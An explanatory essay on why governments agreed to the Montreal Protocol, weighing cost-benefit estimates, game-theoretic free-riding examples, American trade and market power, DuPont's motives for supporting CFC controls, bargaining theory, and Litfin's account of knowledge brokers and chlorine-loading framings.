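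The best-known figures come from later work by EPA analysts, who compared having no controls with two alternatives: only the United States cutting its use, and other countries joining the Protocol. The economist Scott Barrett used the results in his book *Environment and Statecraft* (2005), from which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein took them for *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007). The figures are in billions of 1985 dollars and cover only American costs and benefits.

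| | No controls | United States acts alone | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | – | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| Costs | – | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefits | – | 1,352 | 3,554 |
| Ozone loss by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone loss by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

On these figures, the United States would have gained from making the cuts even if nobody else did. Yet acting alone would have made almost no difference to the ozone layer by 2100, because growing emissions elsewhere would have offset the American cuts. Most of the gain must therefore have come from delaying the damage, which would have protected people in the intervening decades. When other countries joined, American benefits rose by about $2,200 billion at no extra cost to American industry.

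Sunstein concluded that a calculation of this kind largely drove American support for the treaty. As evidence, he quotes Benedick's recollection that the economic advisers' study was "a major break" in the dispute inside the administration. DeCanio's *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration* (2003) also gives economic arguments a significant role in the decision to lead. But the dates limit how much the EPA's table can explain. The EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988) accompanied the final American rules in August 1988, eleven months after governments signed the Protocol. Only the rougher memorandum of May 1987 could have influenced the president's decision. By then the State Department had been asking for deep cuts for six months, so even the memorandum cannot explain the opening American position.

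### When a state gains from acting alone

An example with two countries shows why the United States might have acted alone and still wanted a treaty. Suppose cutting emissions costs each country 10. Country A has many people at risk of skin cancer and gains 15 from each cut, whichever country makes it. Country B gains only 4 from each cut.

| Who cuts | A's net gain | B's net gain |
|---|---|---|
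| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 15 − 10 = 5 | 4 |
| B only | 15 | 4 − 10 = −6 |
| Both | 30 − 10 = 20 | 8 − 10 = −2 |
| Both, and A pays B 8 | 30 − 10 − 8 = 12 | 8 − 10 + 8 = 6 |

A state gains from acting alone when its own share of the benefit from its cut exceeds the cost, regardless of the benefit to other states. Suppose a cut by either of two countries costs that country 10 and brings a benefit of 15 to country A and 4 to country B. A therefore gains by cutting whatever B does, while B would lose 6 by cutting. B's cut would be worth 19 to the two countries together, so its refusal leaves both worse off than they could be. If A paid B between 6 and 15 to cut, both would gain.

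If both countries gained 6 from each cut, neither would act alone, although both would be better off by 2 if they acted together. Economists call this a prisoners' dilemma. Barrett (2000), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, lists protecting the ozone layer among the problems that resemble one. Sunstein denies that it was a standard prisoners' dilemma, because the United States and some other countries had reason to cut whatever others did. Each description can be accurate for different countries. On the EPA's figures, the United States was in A's position, but it still needed a way to bring in countries in B's position.

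### Voluntary cuts

If many countries were in A's position, they would have reduced their emissions without a treaty. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler tested this by comparing how much countries cut their CFC emissions in the late 1980s. In the standard theory of voluntary contributions to a public good, each country does what suits it best given what the others are doing (Nash behaviour). Richer countries can afford to contribute more, and if countries have the same tastes, contributions should rise linearly with income.

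Murdoch and Sandler (1997), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, found almost exactly this pattern. They controlled for political and civil freedom, which had a significant effect, and latitude, which had a marginal one, because either might affect how much a country wanted to protect ozone. The relationship between income and emission cuts was nearly linear, and became linear when they removed possible outliers. An earlier version, *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer* (Sandler and Murdoch 1994), suggested that the treaty might be "more symbolic than a true instance of cooperation". Murdoch and Sandler did not find the same behaviour when they examined a European treaty on sulphur, which falls more heavily on some countries than on others.

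Murdoch and Sandler's result does not show that the treaty was unnecessary. Companies and governments knew from late 1986 that controls were likely, and some may have cut early because they expected them. Their test would count these cuts as voluntary.

Another problem, which Wagner (2009) pointed out in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, is that most of the emission figures were imputed, meaning estimated from other information. The figures showed larger reductions than countries had reported to UNEP, and Wagner argued that the estimation method itself could have created the link with national income. Murdoch and Sandler (2009) replied in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol* that these were the data available to policymakers at the time, so policymakers must have been responding to them. That may be true of what governments believed about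 one another, but the study also needs accurate data on what each government did, and estimates that overstate the cuts cannot provide that.

*Why cooperate?* (Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg, 2003) examined whether countries ratified the Protocol, rather than how much they cut. It used a statistical model in which one country's decision could depend on other countries' decisions, and rejected free riding, or leaving others to pay for a benefit that everyone shares, as a motive. This finding fits Sunstein's account more easily than a prisoners' dilemma, though ratifying a treaty costs less than complying with it, and a poor country with ten years' grace had little to comply with at first.

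### India, China and the fund

India and China had much weaker reasons to join than the United States. They used few CFCs per head but expected to need more as they grew richer. They argued that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had released more than 90 per cent of its CFCs. Skin cancer also mainly threatens people with light skin, so Sunstein suggests that countries with mostly dark-skinned populations had relatively little to gain.

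India and China still had something to gain from a thicker ozone layer, which would prevent cataracts as well as skin cancer. Drawing on a 1997 Canadian study, Sunstein estimates that the Protocol would prevent 129 million cases of cataracts worldwide by 2060, compared with 20.6 million cases of skin cancer. But India and China would receive much of the benefit even if only the rich countries made cuts, as B does in the example when only A acts.

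By 1990 it was clear that neither India nor China would join without financial and technical help. In Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's table, a payment from the fund set up in London moves a country from high abatement cost to low, which changes it from a dragger to a bystander. A bystander will not campaign for a treaty, but it has little reason to stay out. Both delegations acted as bystanders when they promised to recommend the amended text to their governments.

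The rich countries had good reason to pay, since the EPA's figures implied that without wider participation half the ozone layer could disappear by 2100, whatever Americans did. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta think payments work best when they are small relative to the donor's wealth and large relative to the recipient's, and the difference in wealth between the United States and India made such payments possible.

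Payments created a new problem, because every rich country would prefer the others to contribute. Barrett argues that the fund shifted the difficulty from getting rich countries to cut emissions to getting them to pay poor countries to do so. He also thinks the fund made trade restrictions against outsiders more acceptable. Threatening a country that has no interest in a treaty is hard to call fair, but the threat is easier to defend once others have offered to cover that country's costs.

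### Where the estimates of harm came from

One objection to all these accounts is that nobody can observe future cases of skin cancer. In the example, country A acts because it expects to gain 15 from a cut. Before 1974 every government would have put that gain at zero, since no one had suggested that CFCs destroyed ozone. Experts had to estimate the gain before any government could see it as a national interest. This fits the role that *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* gives to the epistemic community.

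The American figures show this dependence. Moore began with "current model projections of ozone depletion" and took the number of deaths from the EPA's risk assessment. The Domestic Policy Council's *Stratospheric Ozone* (1987), a paper for the 20 May meeting, also based its warning about the potentially enormous costs of inaction on that assessment. The EPA's own cost-benefit analysis started from a similar chain of estimates and put a dollar value on the cancers and cataracts that controls would prevent.

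The estimates also changed quickly. In November 1986 the EPA predicted 800,000 additional American deaths by 2075 if emissions kept growing at recent rates, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Decision Near on Curbs Against Ozone Depletion*. Thirteen months later, EPA head Lee Thomas said the Protocol would prevent 3 million deaths, according to the same newspaper's *EPA Seeks Curbs on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*. A later projection that extended to 2165 exceeded 5 million. These totals show that officials had to rely on someone's model to determine the national interest. They cover different periods and rest on different assumptions, so the differences between them do not measure how much scientists had learned.

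The analysts had to make some choices that were not scientific, such as how much a death a century away should count today. At a discount rate of 2 per cent a year, a loss of $1 million in a hundred years is worth about $138,000 now, but at 5 per cent it is worth about $7,600. Sunstein, drawing on DeCanio, notes that the government chose a relatively low rate, which he reads as a degree of altruism towards future Americans. The estimate of national self-interest therefore depended partly on a judgement about what the living owe their descendants, which Haas would call a principled belief.

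Whether this supports Haas depends partly on who counts as a member of his epistemic community. If the EPA officials on the UCLouvain list were members, the community itself produced the American estimates of harm. But several contributors to the American analysis are not on the list. Consultants at a private firm, ICF, did much of the EPA's modelling, the industry supplied some of the cost estimates, and the president's economists did the comparison that reached the Cabinet.

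The ratio was also so large that officials did not need a precise forecast, though they did need to believe that CFCs destroyed ozone and that this would cause many deaths. If the advisers had overestimated the benefits of the first steps fiftyfold, those steps would still have been worth twice their cost. The case for the further 30 per cent cut, which had a smaller ratio, depended more on the models being right.

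Sprinz and Vaahtoranta largely accept the reply. They wrote in 2002 that governments can be moved to act by a perception of risk informed by science, and that this perception may change even when the environment does not. On this view, expert advice can explain why expected harm rose everywhere. It explains less about why Finland and France wanted different treaties when both had access to the same assessments. Skin cancer rates and the cost of giving up CFCs differed between countries whether or not officials listened to atmospheric chemists.

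American policy in 1983 is the clearest case of costs having an independent effect. The National Academy of Sciences' estimates of ozone loss were falling, and American delegates had said in 1982 that they would not have banned aerosols if they had known then what they knew now. Yet in 1983 the United States began to press for international controls. Sunstein points out that it asked other countries only to ban CFCs in spray cans, which it had already done at home, so the proposal would have cost Americans almost nothing.

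## Did American power and the chemical companies decide the outcome?

A government that expects little benefit from a treaty may still sign it if staying out would cost more than joining. The United States could raise the cost of staying out by closing its market to other countries' goods. A few chemical companies would have to supply most of the substitutes for CFCs, so they also influenced what governments thought they could afford. Scholars who explain the outcome by power start from these facts and give atmospheric scientists a smaller role.

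### Access to the American market

Senate bills 570 and 571 of 1987 threatened to restrict imports, which could worry European exporters even if the bills never became law. *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* cites Benedick's testimony that the bills had helped the negotiations. That testimony is not conclusive, because he gave it in May 1987, when other departments were attacking his position and he needed allies in Congress.

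The Protocol made trade pressure part of the treaty. It banned imports of the chemicals from countries outside the treaty, restricted trade in products that contained them, and threatened to ban products made with them (Dugoua 2023, *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*). The threatened ban would cover goods such as circuit boards, which manufacturers cleaned with CFC-113 although none of it remained in the finished product. These rules made it less attractive to stay outside the treaty and let others pay for cleaner production. They also discouraged companies from moving their CFC plants to countries that had not joined.

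The penalty for staying out of the treaty grew as more countries joined. Suppose a country exports affected goods worth 100 and would save 40 by ignoring the treaty. It does better outside if members buy a tenth of those goods, since it loses only 10, but it does better to join if they buy three-quarters, since staying out would lose it 75. The rule therefore needed large markets among the first members, and the United States and the European Community provided them. Dugoua cites Barrett's argument that the trade measures solved the enforcement problem, and Wagner's that they brought about almost universal ratification.

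Trade pressure can explain why a government signed when it doubted the science, or when it believed the science but wanted others to make the cuts. Expert persuasion cannot easily explain either decision. But the threat's effect is hard to measure, because a successful threat never has to be carried out, and a country that joins from fear looks the same as one that joins from conviction. Poorer countries also had other reasons to join, including a ten-year grace period and, after 1990, the prospect of money from the fund.

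The United States did not always get the terms it wanted. The European Community kept the right to meet its consumption limits jointly, and Britain resisted deeper cuts for a year after Montreal. By the London meeting of 1990, the Community wanted to end CFC use by 1997, while the United States and Japan preferred 2000. American pressure cannot explain why the Community wanted a faster phase-out than the United States did.

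The size of the American market also cannot explain why Washington wanted controls. The market was already large in 1982, when American delegates regretted their country's aerosol ban, and the government could have used the same economic power to protect its CFC producers. Haas replies that experts shaped what the United States used its power for. This is a fair answer to a theory based on power alone, but the lawsuit against the EPA and American companies' complaints about unfair competition also helped produce the policy.

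### Technological power

Grundmann notes that the five dominant producers were the American companies DuPont and Allied Chemical, along with Hoechst, ICI and Atochem. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) report in *There's Money in the Air* that DuPont alone had more than half of American capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's in the mid-1970s.

Falkner argues that these companies had "technological power", the ability to direct innovation and decide when to bring new products to market. Governments never seriously considered setting up their own research programmes to find substitutes. They depended on the companies for the new chemicals and for much of their information about how quickly industry could phase out the old ones. A company could therefore make a deadline look realistic or reckless by announcing its own plans.

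Falkner's main example is DuPont's announcement in March 1988 that it supported a complete phase-out. Until then, producers and users had maintained that a phase-out was not feasible. Once the largest producer disagreed, governments could more easily consider one. Hoechst endorsed an eventual phase-out in December 1988 and in April 1989 set itself a deadline of 1995. The West German government adopted a plan to cut CFC use by 95 per cent by 1995 and pressed the rest of the Community to accept that date. Falkner attributes the different deadlines that governments proposed in London largely to the companies. Hoechst was ready to stop early, while DuPont doubted that it could stop by 1997.

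The companies' investments also influenced which substitutes governments protected. The main substitutes were hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which contain chlorine but do less damage to ozone than CFCs, and hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine. DuPont and Atochem invested in both, while ICI concentrated on HFCs. In London the parties had agreed only to a voluntary aim of ending HCFC use by 2040, or by 2020 if possible. By the early 1990s most European governments wanted an early end to some of the substitutes, while the United States and France defended them. Falkner's account explains this disagreement better than Haas's does, because the chemistry of chlorine was the same for every government.

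But the producers could not control their customers. European aerosol companies switched to hydrocarbons, which cost less than HCFCs. In 1988 AT&T and a smaller company, Petroferm, announced that a naturally derived product could clean circuit boards. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 tonnes in 1992, although chemical companies had warned that it would be especially hard to replace. In London, the parties to the Protocol also added the solvent methyl chloroform to the controls, despite industry lobbying at the conference. Falkner concludes that companies influenced the rules but did not dictate them.

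His argument mainly concerns the years after 1987, when governments were deciding how fast to cut CFCs and what to allow in their place. It cannot explain why West Germany was already working towards a phase-out in May 1987, before Hoechst supported one. Hoechst also changed its position after the parliamentary commission on which Paul Crutzen sat had called for a 95 per cent cut, so experts may have influenced the company before it influenced the government.

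Company engineers were also experts whose advice governments needed. But they did not necessarily share the atmospheric scientists' values or policy aim, so they would not belong to the same epistemic community under Haas's definition.

### Did DuPont want controls for profit?

Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont supported international controls partly because it expected to make more money from substitutes. DuPont and other American producers had lost an estimated 20 per cent of the world market because of the American aerosol ban, while ICI and Atochem went on selling CFCs for spray cans. American factories then had too much capacity, and CFC prices stayed flat in real terms for more than a decade. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of CFC-11 and CFC-12, with fewer companies able to make them.

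Few customers would pay that price while they could still buy CFCs. Government controls would force them to switch, and most could bear the expense because the chemicals made up only a small part of the cost of a refrigerator or air conditioner. Unlike the aerosol ban, an international treaty would also bind DuPont's European rivals. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, the company's support for the Protocol depended on assurances from American officials that the terms would not favour those rivals.

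Several facts support the profit hypothesis. DuPont spent about $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s and revived the programme in 1986, before governments signed the treaty. Dialogue Earth reports that DuPont patented a process for making HFC-134a, the leading alternative, in 1980, and applied for more than twenty patents on alternatives around the time of the Montreal meeting. Greenpeace, which was campaigning against the company, quotes Joseph Glas, the head of DuPont's Freon division, on the "tremendous market potential" that regulation would create. But in *Du Pont's position on CFCs* (1988), Glas said the company's position had followed the best available science. He may have believed both, and neither statement establishes what had persuaded managers in 1986.

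Edward Parson, a historian of ozone policy, rejects the idea that a technical breakthrough led DuPont to support controls. He told Grist (2011) that DuPont had described the alternatives in a 1979 report as possible but difficult, at least twice as expensive as CFCs and ten years from use. The company stopped its research soon afterwards and had nothing new to report when the EPA invited it to a workshop in mid-1986. The important advances began in early 1988. Parson traced the story of a secret discovery to a 1993 article based on interviews with executives at ICI, DuPont's competitor. His description matches one that Maxwell wrote with Sanford Weiner. Maxwell and Briscoe later called DuPont's progress "limited" and mentioned a breakthrough only as something that European producers suspected.

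Dugoua tested the story with patent records. She took fourteen molecules that experts had identified as the best candidates to replace CFCs and counted the American patents that mentioned them, by application date. If companies had been hiding finished inventions, the count should have jumped once the treaty made those inventions valuable. Instead, it was flat before 1987 and then rose gradually. A crucial process counts the same as a minor improvement in this method, so it could miss a single important invention. Still, the gradual rise and Parson's account together make a hidden breakthrough unlikely.

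Even without a breakthrough, DuPont could have expected to gain an advantage by developing substitutes faster than its rivals. This weaker version of the hypothesis is plausible, but it does not explain the timing. Parson points out that any competent chemist could have listed the likely substitutes in 1974, yet DuPont spent the following decade opposing controls. INSEAD's *DuPont's Choice* (2026), a business-school case study, still asks why the company did not act in the early 1970s.

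The table compares three possible motives with what DuPont did.

| DuPont's decision | Persuaded by science | Seeking profits from substitutes | Avoiding stricter rules at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops research on substitutes, about 1980 | Poor fit: the Academy's latest estimate of ozone loss was its highest | Good fit: customers would not pay more while CFCs were available | Good fit: the threat of wider federal rules was receding |
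| Accepts a limit on CFC growth, 1986 | Good fit: its own scientists predicted significant losses | Partial fit: a limit would create some demand for substitutes | Good fit: the EPA had a court deadline |
| Announces a phase-out, March 1988 | Good fit: the decision came within days of new findings | Partial fit: the main technical advances were still to come | Good fit: managers expected tighter controls |

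Fear of regulation fits all three decisions, but that fear came partly from scientific evidence. Without the chlorine theory, the EPA would have had no reason to threaten CFC producers.

### Was DuPont itself persuaded?

Haas's case that experts persuaded DuPont is strongest for 1986. That June, Joe Steed, an environmental manager in the Freon division, and the science adviser Mack McFarland modelled how growing CFC production would affect ozone. Using methods and assumptions similar to those in a 1985 international assessment, they found significant ozone loss under almost every scenario. They concluded that the world should hold production at its existing level, and senior managers agreed. But Steed also believed that strict domestic rules were inevitable unless the industry acted first, so even those giving the scientific advice had a commercial reason to recommend a limit.

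The advice also supported only a freeze. During the negotiations DuPont maintained that the science justified a limit on production but not an immediate reduction. Its officials preferred a transition of twenty to thirty years, and Parson says that American producers protested loudly against the 50 per cent cut. Even if scientists had persuaded DuPont to support controls by then, those controls were weaker than the ones governments agreed in Montreal. DuPont eventually accepted the treaty, which Maxwell and Briscoe attribute to its fear of stricter American rules.

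DuPont had new evidence for the phase-out from the Ozone Trends Panel, on which McFarland was the only member from industry. He and Steed recommended the phase-out as soon as the panel published its findings in March 1988, and senior managers accepted within a week. DuPont official Dwight Bedsole later told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effect that week. Managers may not have needed to, because they had been considering a future without CFCs since 1986. CFCs also brought in only 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue in 1987, at below-average margins. Another executive wanted to move quickly because he expected competitors to announce their withdrawal first and take the credit.

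Falkner accepts that the managers' own explanation supports Haas, but points out that the panel's findings did not require any particular policy. Most companies that used CFCs had access to the same report and went on defending the Montreal limits. Scientific evidence therefore seems to have prompted DuPont's decision, while the company's small stake in CFCs and its prospects in substitutes made the decision easier.

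### Turning believers into a winning coalition

Theories of expert influence and theories of power overlap more in a negotiation than their supporters sometimes suggest. In *Challenging conventional explanations of international cooperation*, Sebenius (1992) examined how the "believers" in an epistemic community, who mainly want governments to adopt a policy rather than to gain materially, could build a winning coalition. He defined this as enough supporters to make the policy effective. Believers also have to prevent or break up a blocking coalition. For CFCs, a majority of governments would not have been enough if the main producing countries had stayed out.

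Sebenius analysed bargaining through the zone of possible agreement, meaning the terms that every necessary party prefers to having no agreement. Suppose country A will sign only if the treaty cuts CFCs by at least 40 per cent, and country B only if it cuts them by at most 25 per cent, so no figure satisfies both. B might accept a cut of up to 45 per cent if scientists convince it that ozone loss will be worse than it thought. It might also do so if A threatens to stop buying B's exports unless B signs. Either change opens a zone between 40 and 45 per cent. A historian who knew only that both countries had signed a treaty for 42 per cent could not tell whether B had learned something or given in to a threat.

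Supporters of strict controls can widen the range of possible agreements by trading concessions. They let the European Community meet its consumption limits jointly, and in London they gave its producers more freedom to move production between member states. The Community's negotiators could value these terms without changing their views about chlorine.

Another method is to exclude parties or issues that would prevent an agreement. The Montreal Protocol left HCFCs uncontrolled and took effect without India and China. According to Parson (1997) in *International Environmental Negotiations*, Sebenius later advised climate negotiators to take a similar approach, beginning with modest measures and limited participation, then using reviews to tighten the rules and bring in more countries. He warned that long negotiations tire the first supporters and give opponents time to organise.

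Negotiators can also link one issue to another. The Protocol linked CFC controls to trade, and the London agreement linked them to financial help for developing countries. A government could accept such a package because it wanted the market or the money, even if it expected little benefit from protecting ozone.

The bargaining process may also have favoured strict controls. In a study that Parson reviews, Szell argued that supporters of controls could open with extreme demands, retreat a long way and still obtain tighter rules. Their opponents could not publicly propose anything weaker than the existing rules, and even defending those could hurt them politically. Supporters also pushed for quick decisions when public concern was high, and the measures stayed in place after concern had faded. These advantages would help supporters whether or not their scientific case was sound.

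Bargaining explains the details of the treaty better than expert influence does. EPA officials said in 1986 that only an immediate cut of 85 per cent would stop chlorine building up in the atmosphere. The treaty's 50 per cent cut, joint limits and ten-year grace period were terms that enough governments could accept, rather than a scientific prescription for protecting ozone.

Sebenius complained that Haas's approach had almost no theory of bargaining, but thought it helped explain what the parties wanted. He acknowledged that his own approach does not explain where those preferences come from. It could not have predicted in 1973 that anyone would want to negotiate about CFCs. It is also hard to test, because governments rarely reveal the worst terms they would accept. If a historian infers those limits from the final treaty, the treaty will always appear to lie within the zone of possible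 agreement. Sebenius quoted a similar warning from the economist Thomas Schelling, that "bargaining power" can mean no more than that the winners won.

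## Who translated ozone science into arguments for action?

Bargaining theory starts from what each government thinks a treaty is worth. In the ozone talks, governments judged this partly from forecasts, and somebody had to decide what the forecasts would measure and how many years they would cover. The political scientist Karen Litfin studied those decisions in *Ozone Discourses* (1994), for which she interviewed participants in the Montreal Protocol. The work began as her doctoral thesis, and a related article, *Framing Science* (1995), examined precautionary discourse and the ozone treaties. According to Parson, Litfin set out to test Haas's theory, but her evidence did not fit a simple story in which experts agreed and then brought governments together.

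### Discourse

Litfin defined discourse as a set of linguistic practices and rhetorical strategies embedded in a network of social relations, according to *Knowledge, Power and Order in the Construction of Environmental Politics*, a book chapter about the politics of climate science. Put simply, it is the vocabulary, measures and comparisons people use to deal with a subject. For example, two ministries could correctly calculate road deaths from the same accident records, one per mile driven and the other per inhabitant. The first would probably concentrate on safer roads and cars, while the second might also ask why people drive so far.

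Haas expected experts to agree on what caused a problem and then persuade officials, or take office themselves. Litfin denied that the experts had a finished body of knowledge to deliver. Officials were still arguing about which parts of the science were relevant and what they implied. Parson picks out four features of ozone science in her account:

- Scientists did not fully agree about it.
- It could not tell anyone directly which policy to choose.
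- Nobody could draw policy conclusions from it without economic assumptions, such as how fast CFC use would grow.
- It allowed different interpretations, though not unlimited ones, and these suited different interests.

Scientists also could not control how others used their results. Litfin wrote that knowledge, once produced, became "something of a collective good" that anyone could use in an argument. DuPont's Joe Steed and Mack McFarland used projections in 1986 to argue for a freeze, while EPA staff used similar ones to argue for deep cuts.

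### The brokers

Litfin called the people who translated ozone science into arguments for action "knowledge brokers", intermediaries between the scientists who produce knowledge and the policymakers who use it. Parson described them as low-level, technically sophisticated officials in various ministries. Scientists had helped to frame the issue at first, but Litfin found that many were reluctant to judge the social implications of their research.

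Ministers needed someone to translate the science. According to Benedick, the international assessment that Robert Watson organised from NASA ran to three volumes and nearly 1,100 pages. In Washington, John Hoffman and Stephen Seidel of the EPA best fit Litfin's description of an intermediary. Their agency combined separate studies to estimate how many skin cancer deaths would result from CFC sales, which gave politicians a number they could understand. Watson fits less neatly because he was an atmospheric scientist himself and senior enough to brief a Cabinet committee. But he too acted as an intermediary when he combined competing reports into one and explained the result to officials.

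Governments and groups with other aims had their own interpreters. *Science backs the politically correct* (1995), India Environment Portal's review of Litfin's book, lists the main players as the EPA, industry-related agencies in Britain, France and Japan, UNEP, and environmental groups such as Friends of the Earth. It says their roles depended largely on their ability to "frame and manipulate information". Manipulating information did not require misstating it, since a broker could influence a decision by choosing how far into the future a forecast ran.

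### Forecasts that ran for a century

According to Litfin, a crucial reframing took place in 1986, when attention turned to the effects of long-term growth in CFC production. EPA staff had already made such projections for the Vienna conference of March 1985, and the agency's 1986 workshops gave them a wider audience.

Officials who preferred to wait could describe the situation differently. Benedick recalls that the models predicted no global ozone loss for at least twenty years at existing emission levels. Thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically significant loss over the middle latitudes, and the few available readings of ultraviolet light at the ground showed a decrease. All of this was accurate, and it supported more research or, at most, a freeze.

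The length of the forecast mattered so much because growth compounds. If production rises by 3 per cent a year, it is about a third higher after ten years and about nineteen times as high after a hundred. Nobody could predict the market for refrigerants that far ahead. Analysts ran the projections to 2075 anyway, and showed officials a danger that a twenty-year forecast would have missed. The publisher's description of *Ozone Discourses* likewise credits experts with adding an "intergenerational timeframe" to policymakers' short-term view.

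The skin cancer figures also depended on the period chosen. A longer period included more people who were not yet born, so the total number of deaths rose. The officials who talked about hats and sunglasses instead framed skin cancer as a risthat individuals could manage themselves, which would have led to public health advice rather than limits on industry.

Long-term forecasts gave governments a strong reason to control CFCs but a weaker one to cut them deeply. If the alternative is a century of growth, stopping that growth prevents most of the harm. The president's economic advisers had found a much stronger case for the first steps than for the further cut. Supporters of deeper cuts therefore needed other arguments.

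### Precaution and the ozone hole

One of those arguments was precaution, the idea that a serious possible harm can justify action before anyone has proved it. American campaigners had used this reasoning against the EPA. *How the Montreal Protocol Applied The Age-Old Philosophy of the Precautionary Principle* (Morris, 2021) credits a petition written by the environmental lawyer Alan Miller with forcing the agency to adopt an action plan long before the science was certain.

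Both sides in the negotiations spoke of precaution, and the European Community described a modest reduction as precautionary. Negotiators could agree to be cautious and still disagree about how large a cut caution required. Their answer depended partly on how far they trusted the forecasts, which the ozone hole gave them reason to doubt.

Negotiators claimed not to be considering the Antarctic ozone hole, because nobody had yet reliably attributed it to CFCs. Benedick says that most scientists regarded it as an anomaly, since it did not fit the models and could have had natural causes. Litfin argues that the hole was still crucial, because it made some interpretations of the accepted science more believable and others less. Anyone who relied on the modellers' forecast of mild ozone loss under a worldwide freeze on CFCs now had to explain why the models had not predicted that springtime ozone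 over Antarctica would fall about 40 per cent below its 1960s level.

The name "ozone hole" may have added to the alarm. Grundmann credits Sherwood Rowland, who was campaigning for a general ban on CFCs, with coining the metaphor. The ozone recovered towards the end of each spring, so "seasonal thinning" would have been just as accurate and much less frightening.

Leaving the Antarctic ozone hole out of the official scientific basis probably made it easier to conclude a treaty in September 1987, though one with moderate cuts. Supporters of a ban could have cited the hole as proof against CFCs and demanded an immediate phase-out, but their opponents would then have attacked the proof. Opponents could have called the hole an open question and reasonably asked for a delay, because a scientific expedition was investigating it during the Montreal negotiations and announced preliminary results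 about two weeks after the signing. With the hole excluded, the negotiators didn't have to wait for those results. They may not have excluded it for that purpose, since its cause was still unknown.

It is hard to prove that the ozone hole influenced people who said they were ignoring it. The United States had asked only for an aerosol ban before the discovery and proposed deep cuts eighteen months after it, which is consistent with such an influence. But the growth projections and the lawsuit against the EPA date from the same period and could also explain the change. Rowland said the hole "changed everything", which is useful testimony, though he had wanted strict controls since 1974.

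### Counting chlorine

According to Litfin, negotiators after 1987 increasingly judged policies by their effect on chlorine loading, the total amount of chlorine in the stratosphere, rather than their effect on ozone, about which scientists agreed less. EPA officials had already argued in terms of chlorine loading in 1986.

A simplified example shows why this measure favoured large cuts. Suppose the air contains 100 units of a long-lived CFC, sunlight destroys 1 per cent of the total each year, and the world releases 6 units a year.

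| Policy | Yearly emissions | Change in the first year | Amount in the air after 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 6 | +5 | 266 |
| Cut by half | 3 | +2 | 166 |
| Cut by five-sixths | 1 | 0 | 100 |
| Complete phase-out | 0 | −1 | 67 |

The amount in the air more than doubles even if emissions are frozen, and it still rises if they fall by half, as they were meant to under the Montreal Protocol. Only a cut of about 83 per cent, close to the 85 per cent that British scientists calculated for CFC-12, stops the increase.

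The rival measure was the predicted change in total ozone. A freeze looked adequate by that measure, partly because the models predicted that ozone gains at low altitudes would offset losses higher up. Predictions of total ozone were also less stable, as the National Academy of Sciences' changing estimates had shown. Revised reaction rates changed the predicted ozone loss from a given amount of chlorine, but had little effect on forecasts of the chlorine itself. However, using chlorine as the measure required negotiators to assume that additional chlorine was harmful even when the models predicted little loss of ozone.

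New findings in 1988 made that assumption easier to defend and gave negotiators a target. Benedick explains that the natural level of chlorine was 0.6 parts per billion, and it had no evident effect on Antarctic ozone until it passed two. By 1988, chlorine had reached three and was still rising. Studies indicated that holding it at that level would make the Antarctic loss permanent, so it had to fall to two or lower, as in the early 1970s. In the table, only a complete phase-out reduces the amount in the air, and removing a third of it takes about forty years.

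The chlorine target also strengthened the case for controlling other chemicals. Defining the problem as chlorine rather than CFCs gave governments a reason to include the solvent methyl chloroform, as they did in London in 1990. Scientists still use the measure. NOAA, NASA and the European Commission's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022) lists the continuing decline in total chlorine and bromine from long-lived chemicals among the Protocol's major achievements.

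### Framing and credible science

One possible objection is that all these framings worked only because the chemistry was sound. Nobody would count chlorine without believing that it destroys ozone. Litfin partly accepted this when she wrote that the science did not allow unlimited interpretations, and earlier history supports it. Rowland was warning about skin cancer from 1974, but Grundmann notes that many colleagues regarded him as an extremist in the 1970s and early 1980s. His warnings did not keep CFCs on the political agenda when the Academy's estimates fell.

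Concern revived in 1985 partly because the EPA assumed that emissions would grow, and not because the chemistry had improved. Credible science seems to have been necessary for arguments for action to succeed, but it was compatible with anything from a freeze to a phase-out, and most of the negotiation was about where in that range to settle.

Litfin's method can't show how much difference the framing made. Parson points out that she did not propose a specific alternative hypothesis or systematically examine other factors, and that she acknowledged her approach could not test rival explanations. According to *Knowledge, Power and Order in the Construction of Environmental Politics*, she also did not work out what resources and authority each group had. The EPA could pay for market forecasts and host international workshops, and the State Department could take the results to foreign governments.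 The long forecasts may have prevailed partly because a powerful state was promoting them.

Parson also thinks Litfin exaggerated how much negotiators need to agree on the facts. In her view, a shared picture of the facts makes a policy deal easier to reach almost by definition. But people can sometimes make a deal because they disagree about the future. Suppose one government expects ozone to fall by 5 per cent and another expects no change. Both might sign a treaty that requires cuts only if ozone falls by 3 per cent, since the second government expects never to have to make them. Negotiators considered such agreements in the early 1980s. One difficulty is that the parties must agree on when the threshold has been reached, and scientists took ten years to establish that global ozone was declining.

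### Brokers and the epistemic community

Many of the brokers were also members of Haas's epistemic community. *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* describes the community as atmospheric scientists and "concerned policymakers", and the UCLouvain list of members includes Watson and staff from two EPA offices. The publisher's description of Litfin's own book closely resembles Haas's account, attributing the treaties to a small group of experts who persuaded most of the world's nations without conventional political or economic resources.

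People belong to an epistemic community because of what they believe and want, whereas a broker is anyone who interprets research for policymakers. McFarland was a broker for DuPont's managers while the company was still resisting immediate cuts. Rowland belonged to the community, but he was interpreting research he had helped produce.

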